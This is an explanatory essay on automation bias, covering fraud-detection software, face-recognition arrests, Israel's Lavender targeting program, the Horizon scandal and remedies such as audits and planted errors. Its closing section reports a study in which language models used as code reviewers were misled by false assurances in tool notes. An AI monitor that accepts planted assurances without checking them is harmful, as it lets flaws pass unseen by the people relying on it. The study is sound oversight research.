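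Some evidence comes from companies that already scan voluntarily. In 2024, Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports of suspected abuse through an American clearing house and judged 99,375 of them, or 48%, not to be criminal under German law. Officers therefore had to sort through roughly one irrelevant report for every relevant one. The 48% is not the software's false positive rate, since some of the material may be illegal in the US and some reports may have come from people. The other 106,353 reports concerned possible crimes, many of which police might never have heard of otherwise.

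A false report can do lasting damage. In one American case, a father photographed his young son for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

The European Parliament's 2023 position would restrict scanning to people or groups already under suspicion and exempt encrypted messages. That would reduce the number of messages checked and raise the base rate among them. In November 2025, the EU member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position but supported making voluntary scanning permanent. The temporary rule allowing voluntary scanning was due to expire in April 2026, and at the end of 2025 Parliament and the governments still had to negotiate a final law.

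### Compared with what?

Deciding more claims increases the number of correct decisions as well as the number of errors. The large system at the start of this section makes 7,000 wrong decisions and 993,000 right ones. If caseworkers would have got 3% of the same million claims wrong, they would have made 30,000 errors, so the system makes 23,000 fewer. Critics who quote only the 7,000 errors make the same kind of mistake as a vendor who quotes only the accuracy. Assuming that the errors are equally serious, the system is worse than the caseworkers only if their error rate is below 0.7%.

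A lower error rate than a caseworker's is a strong argument for using a machine if it takes over work that people were already doing at the same volume. Often, though, the volume grows. An office that could investigate 10,000 claims by hand may use software to screen a million, and most of the people it then judges would otherwise not have been investigated. For them, the fair comparison is with no investigation. So even if the software makes errors less often than a caseworker, the office still has to weigh the honest people it newly accuses against the fraud it newly finds.

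Live face recognition is mostly of this second kind, because no team of officers could compare millions of passers-by with 18,000 photographs. Its results still look good beside those of other police methods. The 2026 deployments led to about 1,500 arrests and 17 false alerts, while roughly seven in ten stop-and-searches in England and Wales end with no further action. This comparison is rough, because a search that finds nothing is not necessarily a mistake and an arrest is not a conviction. It also leaves out the objection that scanning everyone is wrong even if the software makes no mistakes. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (Reuters, 2026) reports that campaigners object to the principle as well as the accuracy.

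People and software both do retrospective searches, so their error rates should be directly comparable. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the Met identified 10,431 suspects' images, 2,126 of them with face recognition software and the rest through people, according to figures in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). A former detective cites these figures as a reason to spend more on staff, but they don't show how many identifications by people or software were wrong. The Met could find out by having independent examiners check a random sample of each.

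## How institutions turn an accuracy figure into permission to act

Checking a random sample is a good way to measure how often a system is right, but an institution may treat a good result as a reason to stop checking. +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that the Israeli military did this in October 2023. It said that intelligence staff checked a sample of people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants and found that 90% of the marks were right, and that from then on officers could approve people for bombing with almost no review. The military disputes this account.

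In the same way, the director of the benefits office might read that the software is 95% accurate and issue a rule that staff may approve a flag without opening the file but must write a page of reasons to reject one. The caseworker might think the software is poor and still approve nearly every flag, because approving is now quick and she can cite the rule if a claimant complains. The director can defend the rule by citing the 95% figure. The experiments on stated accuracy can't detect this effect, because their participants were free to decide how much weight to give the figure.

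Such a rule can be sensible. A bank that blocks a card for an hour after a suspicious payment doesn't need someone to study every alert. How much review an institution can safely drop depends on how much harm an error does and on whether the cases it decides still resemble the ones used in the test.

### The officers' account of Lavender

Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told Abraham (2024) that the Lavender system analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A higher rating meant a higher estimated chance that the person belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target.

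The demand for more targets came before the test. In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed family homes only to kill senior commanders, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each of them. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the military decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, whatever his rank. The list of targets grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, too many for staff to investigate in the old way.

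At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found it 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The military then approved sweeping use of the program. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone, and the sources said they had to treat its output much like an order. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people.

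A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no female members. This check would catch cases where Lavender had marked a woman. But B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and hearing a man's voice on the phone would not reveal such a mistake. After the check, the strike still depended on an assessment of how many civilians it might kill.

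Another officer described the protocol for cases where nobody could be sure the machine was right: "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it." The 90% accuracy rate may be a reason to adopt a policy, but officers can't tell from it whether a particular man is a militant.

### The military's account and the later dispute

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said in a statement to the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that its procedures require an assessment of the expected civilian harm for each target.

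Human Rights Watch published a technical analysis in September 2024 that casts doubt on part of this. It drew on a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used it in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the claim that no AI system tries to predict who is a terrorist, but it took place before the war, so it can't show how officers used the tool during the war.

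The tool in the lecture used positive-unlabelled learning. Its developers gave it data on people the military already believed were militants and on a much larger group of unlabelled people, and it looked for people in the second group who resembled those in the first. Nobody had confirmed that the unlabelled people were civilians, so anyone the program picked out from that group could be an error or a militant the military had not known about. Since the training data could not show which, the only way to find out was to investigate people individually, as the staff who checked the sample reportedly did.

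A book by Unit 8200's commander gives examples of features that could raise a person's rating in such a system, including belonging to a chat group with a known militant and often changing one's phone or address. Many civilians change both during a war. Human Rights Watch cautions that nobody can know exactly which data Lavender uses without access to the system, and says it could not document when and where the military used these tools.

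Much of the disagreement may be about whether officers followed the rules. Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless* that the military describes how the tools and targeting are supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Cox, a former military lawyer who replied to the article, objected that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed. He thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the military cared about the law and used technology to improve its targeting.

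The officers' account is detailed, and the lecture supports the part about how the program worked, but nobody outside the military has confirmed the sample or its result. The Guardian reported the same 90%, and Ynet summarised that report, but the Guardian's information came from the same six officers. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that there has been no independent audit of the 10% error rate. On the other side, a directive that requires an independent examination doesn't prove that one took place. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia for a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

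The dispute resumed in 2026 over *NAZA*, a film by Abraham and Rachel Szor with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses. The military replied that Lavender is a database that assists analysts, that AI has never independently selected targets to strike, and that the witnesses mostly knew only the early stages of the process, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some witnesses had taken part in final authorisation, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece hostile to the film. Because the witnesses talk about different subjects and the film does not independently verify what they say, as The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes, their accounts do not amount to 24 confirmations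 of the claims about Lavender.

### What the 90% would mean

If the reported figures are right, the 90% is an estimate of Lavender's positive predictive value, because the staff checked people it had already marked. It doesn't measure overall accuracy or how many militants the program missed. If 10% of the 37,000 marks were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people.

The true number could be higher or lower by chance alone. Abraham gives the size of the sample only as several hundred. If it was 300 and 30 of the marks were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is

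10% ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300)

or 6.6% to 13.4%. Applied to 37,000 people, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong marks. With a sample of 700, the range would be about 2,900 to 4,500.

The figure of 3,700 counts people marked, so it is neither an estimate of the deaths that Lavender's errors caused nor an upper limit on them. It is not publicly known how many of the 37,000 the military attacked, and a strike on a home could also kill relatives and neighbours whom Lavender had never marked. Two of the officers said that the rules at first allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, but the military denies that it had automatic thresholds of this kind.

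The same results could have produced a much more impressive figure. Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza, so 3,700 wrong marks would be a false positive rate of about 0.16%. Even if it had also missed 10,000 militants, it would have classified more than 99% of the population correctly. The 90% figure was more useful to the officers, who saw only people Lavender had marked.

The 90% figure also depends on the accuracy of the manual check. If the staff relied on the same phone records as the program, a phone that had changed hands could have led both to the same error, and the staff would have counted that error as a correct result.

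### When the threshold or the definition changes

The 90% accuracy figure applied to people above the threshold in use when the staff drew their sample. B. said that the threshold later moved. On days without enough highly rated targets, the military attacked people with lower ratings. The table uses invented numbers to show how lowering the threshold can affect accuracy.

| | People marked | Wrongly marked | Share of marks that are right |
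|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Added by lowering the threshold | 17,000 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Everyone marked | 37,000 | 8,800 | 76% |

An officer who still believed the 90% accuracy figure would expect 3,700 errors on this list, but there are 8,800. Even 76% would be too high on a day when the military had run out of highly rated targets, because everyone it then attacked would come from the middle row, where four in ten marks are wrong.

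A change in who counts as a target can make the figure misleading even if the program marks the same people. Abraham describes the 90% once as the share affiliated with Hamas and once as the share who belonged to its armed wing. These are different groups, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. The military itself states that a lawful target must belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. If 270 of 300 sampled people had ties to Hamas but 40 of them were civil defence workers who did no fighting, Lavender would be 90% accurate at finding people tied to Hamas and 77% accurate at finding fighters.

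B., one of the officers, said that the military sometimes defined an operative more broadly, and that Lavender then flagged police and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained the program, said that its training data included civil defence workers. A program trained on their data will flag others who communicate as they do, many of them civilians.

The length of the list is another reason to doubt the 90% figure. If 90% of 37,000 marks were right, Lavender had found about 33,300 militants. Before the war, Israeli officials put Hamas's fighting force at about 30,000, and Islamic Jihad had several thousand more. Lavender would have had to find nearly all of them, at its widest setting, while making few mistakes. It seems more likely that the share of correct marks had fallen below 90% by then, or that "operative" had come to include people who did not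 fight.

### Arrests after a face match

American police departments often have written policies that treat a face recognition match as an investigative lead, which officers must back up with other evidence before they arrest anyone. But the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025) found 15 departments in 12 states that had arrested people picked out by software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

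The reporters knew of eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face match. These cases can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests began with a match, and many departments do not disclose when they have used the software. But the cases show in detail how officers came to believe they had corroborated a match when they had not.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Court records from his lawsuit show that a detective had put his photograph in a line-up after a facial recognition search. A security contractor picked him out, but she had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the shop's video, so she was comparing the same two faces as the software. The city settled in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match followed by a line-up.

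An eyewitness can fail in the same way. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams that April after a face search and a victim's identification. The victim had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, and data from Williams's phone put him miles away at the time. A search of a large database finds people who look like the culprit. If the culprit isn't among them, the victim may well pick a lookalike from the line-up, so the identification adds little to the face match.

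In 2026, WDAY News reported that Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, had spent more than five months in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. After software matched her face to the suspect's, a detective looked at her photographs and judged that her features, build and hair fitted the suspect's. This review mostly repeated the comparison the software had already made. Her bank records, which showed that she had been in Tennessee, were a different kind of evidence, like the payroll records in the benefits office.

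None of this shows that a published accuracy figure led to the arrests. The officers may not have known any figure and simply found the likeness convincing. The institutional failure also differed. Abraham's sources said that the military's rules had stopped requiring a proper review, whereas in the American cases the rules generally required one, but supervisors, prosecutors or judges let the arrest go ahead without it.

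### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales can accept a computer's output without seeing any test result, because they presume that the computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement, partly on the assumption that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by someone typing in wrong data. After the repeal, the courts returned to an older presumption about mechanical instruments.

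The Post Office had just introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters cover it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British authorities prosecuted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those cases.

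Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that the Horizon system might be at fault. The prosecutor replied that nobody claimed Horizon was perfect, but it was robust and she would have noticed a computer problem. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019, the High Court found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 had not been remotely robust and that its bugs could cause false shortfalls.

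Even a robust system would have been weak evidence in these cases. Suppose 12,000 branches each draw up accounts once a month and Horizon gets 99.9% of the accounts right. (These figures are invented.) It then makes 144 errors a year. If half of them show money missing, there are 72 false shortfalls. If 72 sub-postmasters really take money each year, half of all the shortfalls are false, yet the prosecutor could still truthfully tell each jury that the computer is right 99.9% of the time.

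A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly, but she needs evidence, and in the Horizon cases the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it. Sub-postmasters could not see the records of known bugs or find out whether Fujitsu's staff had changed their branch's data remotely. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in a 2024 Act.

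The presumption remained law after the convictions were overturned. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it, but it had not changed by the end of the year. Changing it is difficult partly because nearly every criminal case now includes some computer record. The ministry did not want to require proof of reliability for routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, so any new rule has to distinguish these from the output of a system like Horizon.

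Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and the Post Office had no accuracy rate for it comparable to Lavender's 90%. Calling the system "robust" served much the same purpose, because the Post Office used that general claim as a reason to disbelieve particular people.

### Is this automation bias?

In all three cases, people acted, or reportedly acted, on a machine's output with too little checking. Automation bias is one possible reason. If the reviewers would have checked more had they known how often the machine was wrong, they probably trusted it too much. If they already knew and still didn't check, the cause is likely to be something other than too much trust.

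The officers who used Lavender said they knew that about one in ten of the people it marked was marked wrongly. At that rate, an hour-long check that caught half of the errors would take one wrongly marked person off the list for every 20 hours of work. Checking all 37,000 people this way would take 100 analysts about a month, working 12 hours a day. An army that knew this and chose to spend 20 seconds on each person would have done so because it was short of analysts, unwilling to wait, or prepared to accept a great many deaths by mistake, not because it overestimated the program.

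One of the officers defended the decision by saying, roughly, that in a war it was not worth spending an intelligence officer's time on a junior militant, and that one had to accept the program's margin of error. The same reasoning apparently applied to weapons. The officers said that the military preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because guided ones were expensive and scarce, which saved money but endangered whoever else was in the building. These were choices about how much time and money to spend on junior militants, and better information about Lavender's accuracy would probably not have changed them.

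Trust in the program still seems to have played some part. B. said that officers checked more at first and stopped once they saw that Lavender was usually right, which is consistent with complacency. He also trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving officer may well judge badly, but that is at least as good a reason to use the program alongside a careful review as to use it instead of one. RUSI's commentary attributes the hurried reviews to automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue, and nobody has the data to say how much each contributed.

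The evidence of pressure to produce more targets is fairly strong. B. said superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets. The military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. He was told the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

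Elliott calculates from the military's announcements that it struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty and doubts that they could review the targets properly. On his numbers, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is short but far longer than 20 seconds. Cox replied that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target. These strikes came before the reported approval of Lavender, so they are evidence of general haste rather than of reliance on the program.

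Rapid approval is not peculiar to Israel. The Conversation repeats an American officer's description of agreeing with a military system's conclusions: "Accept. Accept, Accept".

Many sub-postmasters were sure that Horizon was wrong and repeatedly rang its helpline to say so, but they had no power to overrule it. They had to accept its figures to go on trading, and the Post Office interpreted their contracts as making them liable for the shortfalls. In the Post Office's records, their signatures looked the same as those of people who agreed with the figures. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed accounts they did not believe.

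Police officers could often check a match with little effort. A detective could have compared Trevis Williams's height with the victim's description in a minute. But it was Williams who suffered for the mistake, spending more than two days in jail, so the officers had little to lose by not checking. Automation bias could also explain the omission, as could the much older habit of ignoring evidence that points away from a suspect.

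It can also be hard to tell whether an accuracy figure caused a policy or only excused it. One sign is whether the institution set a pass mark before the test. If the Israeli military had decided in advance to keep full reviews unless the sample reached 95%, a result of 90% would have stopped the change. If it would have gone ahead even at 80% because it needed the targets, the sample made little difference to what the officers did and mainly gave them a justification to offer when asked.

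## Which measures reduce unwarranted reliance

A pass mark is useful only if it applies to a figure that describes the decisions staff will make. In the benefits office, "95% accurate" does not describe those decisions, because the caseworker sees only flagged claims and more than a quarter of those flags are wrong. The easiest remedy is therefore to state the accuracy for flagged claims alone.

### Restating the figure

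Suppose a vendor advertises its fraud software as "99% accurate" because its sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, and that one claim in 100 at the office is fraudulent. Out of 100,000 claims, the software flags 990 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones and 990 of the 99,000 honest ones. The office could replace the vendor's slogan with this notice:

> About 500 of every 1,000 claims that the software flags here are honest. According to the vendor, it misses about 10 of every 1,000 fraudulent claims. Last spring our investigators examined 400 flagged claims and found that 204 were honest. They also examined a random sample of 2,000 unflagged claims and found no fraud.

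The local test gives good evidence about the flags but weak evidence about missed fraud. Even if it finds no missed fraud in 2,000 claims, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15%, or nearly 150 missed frauds in 100,000 claims. At that rate, the software would miss about 130 of every 1,000 frauds instead of 10. These investigations account for most of the cost of the notice, so a small office could start with the flags.

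A notice like this could help officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The system doesn't display the 18% figure, so the officials probably don't know it.

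The two figures conflict less than they seem to. The 3.2% includes low-risk ratings, which may nearly all be right, and an 18% risk may be high compared with other prisoners' risk. But an official who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" is badly mistaken, and one line on the screen could correct the mistake.

Such notices may work, because people understand counts more easily than percentages, and Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people relied less on a poor adviser once they knew its accuracy. However, the participants in that study were playing a guessing game, and there seem to be no trials with professional reviewers. The notice also doesn't identify which 500 flags are wrong, so the caseworker can use it only to decide how carefully to check.

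### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to have the caseworker judge the claim before seeing the software's conclusion. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response and makes people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose.

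Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were right. In the ordinary version, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In the three forcing versions, participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

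| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so forcing must have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

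The result was also weaker on a stricter measure. When an answer had to include the best replacement as well, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. On that measure, forcing clearly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, but its effect on the others was too small to distinguish from chance. The three forcing versions did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't favor deciding first over the other two.

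Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of having people decide before seeing an AI's rating, without combining this with other measures. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which contradicted the statements in the last case. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

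That apparently large benefit mainly shows that wrong advice does damage. When the people who had judged first saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. In the other group, 34% did so at the same step, and the difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up with the AI's rating, 32 with the right one and 32 with "medium". The advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it persuaded them.

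*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing measures reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. In Yin's speed-dating experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the model's prediction, but they still followed it more often when its stated accuracy was high.

Forcing also takes time, and people tend to find the most effective versions frustrating. It is also harder to use in the benefits office, because the caseworker receives only flagged claims and so knows the software's answer as soon as a file reaches her. To hide that answer, the office would have to mix unflagged claims into her pile. Adding one for every flagged claim would double her work, although the office would also learn something about the fraud the software misses.

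### Combining independent answers

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice keeps their judgement independent only until they see it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose never showing the advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges the case alone, breaks the tie.

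Let h be each person's accuracy and a the machine's. If all the errors are independent, the accuracy of this procedure is

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. In the second term, the machine is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the machine and the second person are right. With people who are 75% accurate and a machine that is 90% accurate, the sum is 67.5% + 5.6% + 16.9%, or 90%. The office would need a second person in 30% of cases and would be no more accurate than if it always followed the machine.

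The procedure overrules the machine only when two people separately reject its answer, so it improves accuracy only if those joint rejections are usually right. Overall accuracy rises to 95% with people who are 85% accurate, but falls to 79% with people who are 60% accurate.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on data from ten earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. They combined the AI's answers with answers that people had given without help. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The gain was 4.45 percentage points overall, but only 0.2 points in one dataset. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

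However, the gain came from cases where the AI was right, not from catching more of its mistakes. The AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure was about 10 points more accurate than people who saw the advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than they were.

The reason lies in the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Presumably the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

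Independent judgement therefore mainly reduces underreliance. It suits an office that cares about the total number of mistakes. An office that worries most about the machine's errors, because they all affect the same kind of claimant, might reasonably reject it.

For people who were weak at the task, having a strong second person as tie-breaker raised accuracy 17 points above what they achieved with AI advice, so it makes sense to save the best staff for disagreements. But nobody in the study worked under this procedure. Someone who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement may look less carefully, which could also be why Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

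### Explanations

*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's answers reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the earlier formula for when a check is worth the effort. For example, a caseworker can check a flag in a minute if the explanation is "Declared earnings of £900, tax record shows £1,400" and both documents are attached. The explanation "Unusual claim pattern" saves her no work and may only make the flag more persuasive.

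Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a different kind of explanation, a chart showing how biased an AI was and against whom. They asked 48 people in the US to decide whether to grant parole to candidates based on real criminal records. Participants decided alone, with the AI's recommendation, and with both the recommendation and the chart. The recommendations and charts were simulated.

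Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). There was also little reliance to reduce. Half of the recommendations were wrong by design, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with about 50%. The measure also counts agreement with right and wrong recommendations alike, so it can't show whether people became better at telling them apart. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

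The study's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates was 27 points when they worked alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. But participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in these conditions respectively, and chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Unbiased people who were right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand found no such problem, but these figures are too close to the observed gaps to ignore. A clear drawback of the charts was that participants found the system harder to use.

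### Planting known errors

These measures change what a reviewer sees before she decides. An institution can also test whether her reviews catch anything. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. This gives her practice and lets her employer estimate how many real weapons she would catch.

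Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback may help people miss fewer rare targets. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that this practice helped, while several other remedies failed. It worked by making people readier to report a target, so it probably increases false alarms as well.

A study of automated advice found something similar. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. With so few participants, the study is only modest evidence that showing people an aid's failures reduces unwarranted reliance.

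The benefits office could mix 50 old flags, which investigators have already proved wrong, into every 1,000 new ones. If the caseworker rejects 30 of the 50, she catches about 60% of such errors, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The old flags would add 5% to her work, and the office would have to make sure that her answers on them don't stop anyone's payment.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Beck's participants caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, so an office that planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

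### Auditing cases without a flag

Someone has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to find the fraud that the software misses, because errors planted in the caseworker's pile can't reveal fraud that never reaches her. Suppose the original software, with its 80% sensitivity, handles 100,000 claims in a year and leaves 89,000 unflagged, 2,000 of them fraudulent. An audit of 1,000 unflagged claims would find about 22 frauds. Allowing for chance, the office could conclude that the software had missed between about 1,200 and 3,000 frauds, so its sensitivity was between about 73% and 87%.

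That is a rough answer for 1,000 investigations, nearly all of which would intrude on honest people. Still, there is no good substitute, because if the office investigates only flagged claims, it can't discover a kind of fraud that the software never flags. Neither can a vendor who trains the next version on the office's records.

The sample has to be random. A manager who picks suspicious-looking claims may find more fraud, but she can't use the result to estimate how much remains.

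### Time and authority

A reviewer who detects an error also needs the time and the power to correct it. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four small groups of specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline marks.

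The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, so they provide evidence about what the work is like but not about which method is best. Faas and colleagues also draw on Sterz and colleagues, who argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, controls her own actions and is motivated to do the job properly. A caseworker with two minutes per file may not know enough to recognise a problem, even if her office has the payroll records.

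Protected time for checking is easy to justify when many flags are wrong. If each check costs £20, checks catch half of the errors, and each missed error costs £1,000, then checking all 110 flags, 30 of them wrong, would cost £2,200 and save £15,000. If 99% of the flags were right, the same checks would save only £550, and the office would do better to check a sample.

How much people defer to a machine depends partly on small details of procedure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests slowing users down at critical points with an extra click or a disclaimer. This may help if the extra step comes before accepting the output, but the usual design puts the extra step on changing it. On the screens that Agudo and colleagues modelled on public-sector systems, people could confirm the AI's rating with one click but had to choose a new rating to change it.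 Beck's participants corrected fewer suggestions when correcting took more work. The director who demands a page of reasons for every rejected flag could instead ask for one line of reasons for every flag, whether accepted or rejected.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

An office might use a second AI to review the first one's output, since software doesn't get tired. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied a similar setup. They had language models check short pieces of computer code for security flaws, using notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a necessary safety check was present or false alarms that it was missing.

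False assurances misled the models more than false alarms did. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. With false alarms about repaired code, its accuracy on that code rose from 67% to 79%. The model usually looked for and found a check that a note said was missing, but when a note said a check was present, it often accepted this without looking. In its answers, it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but, by the same count, only 28% of the false assurances.

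Six of the seven models in a follow-up test showed the same pattern. This pattern resembles omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm to prompt them to look.

Telling the models to be careful did not work reliably. The best instruction raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances by 18 points at first, but by only 7 points on new code, a gain that could have been chance. It worked better to have the model first check each note against the code, then do the audit with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. This raised detection from 54% to 66% in a test that Liu and Gao had specified in advance. For a second model, the gain was 6 points and not statistically significant.

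In the separate check, Deepseek-chat rejected 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones, but it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. A checker like that in the benefits office might clear many real cases of fraud.

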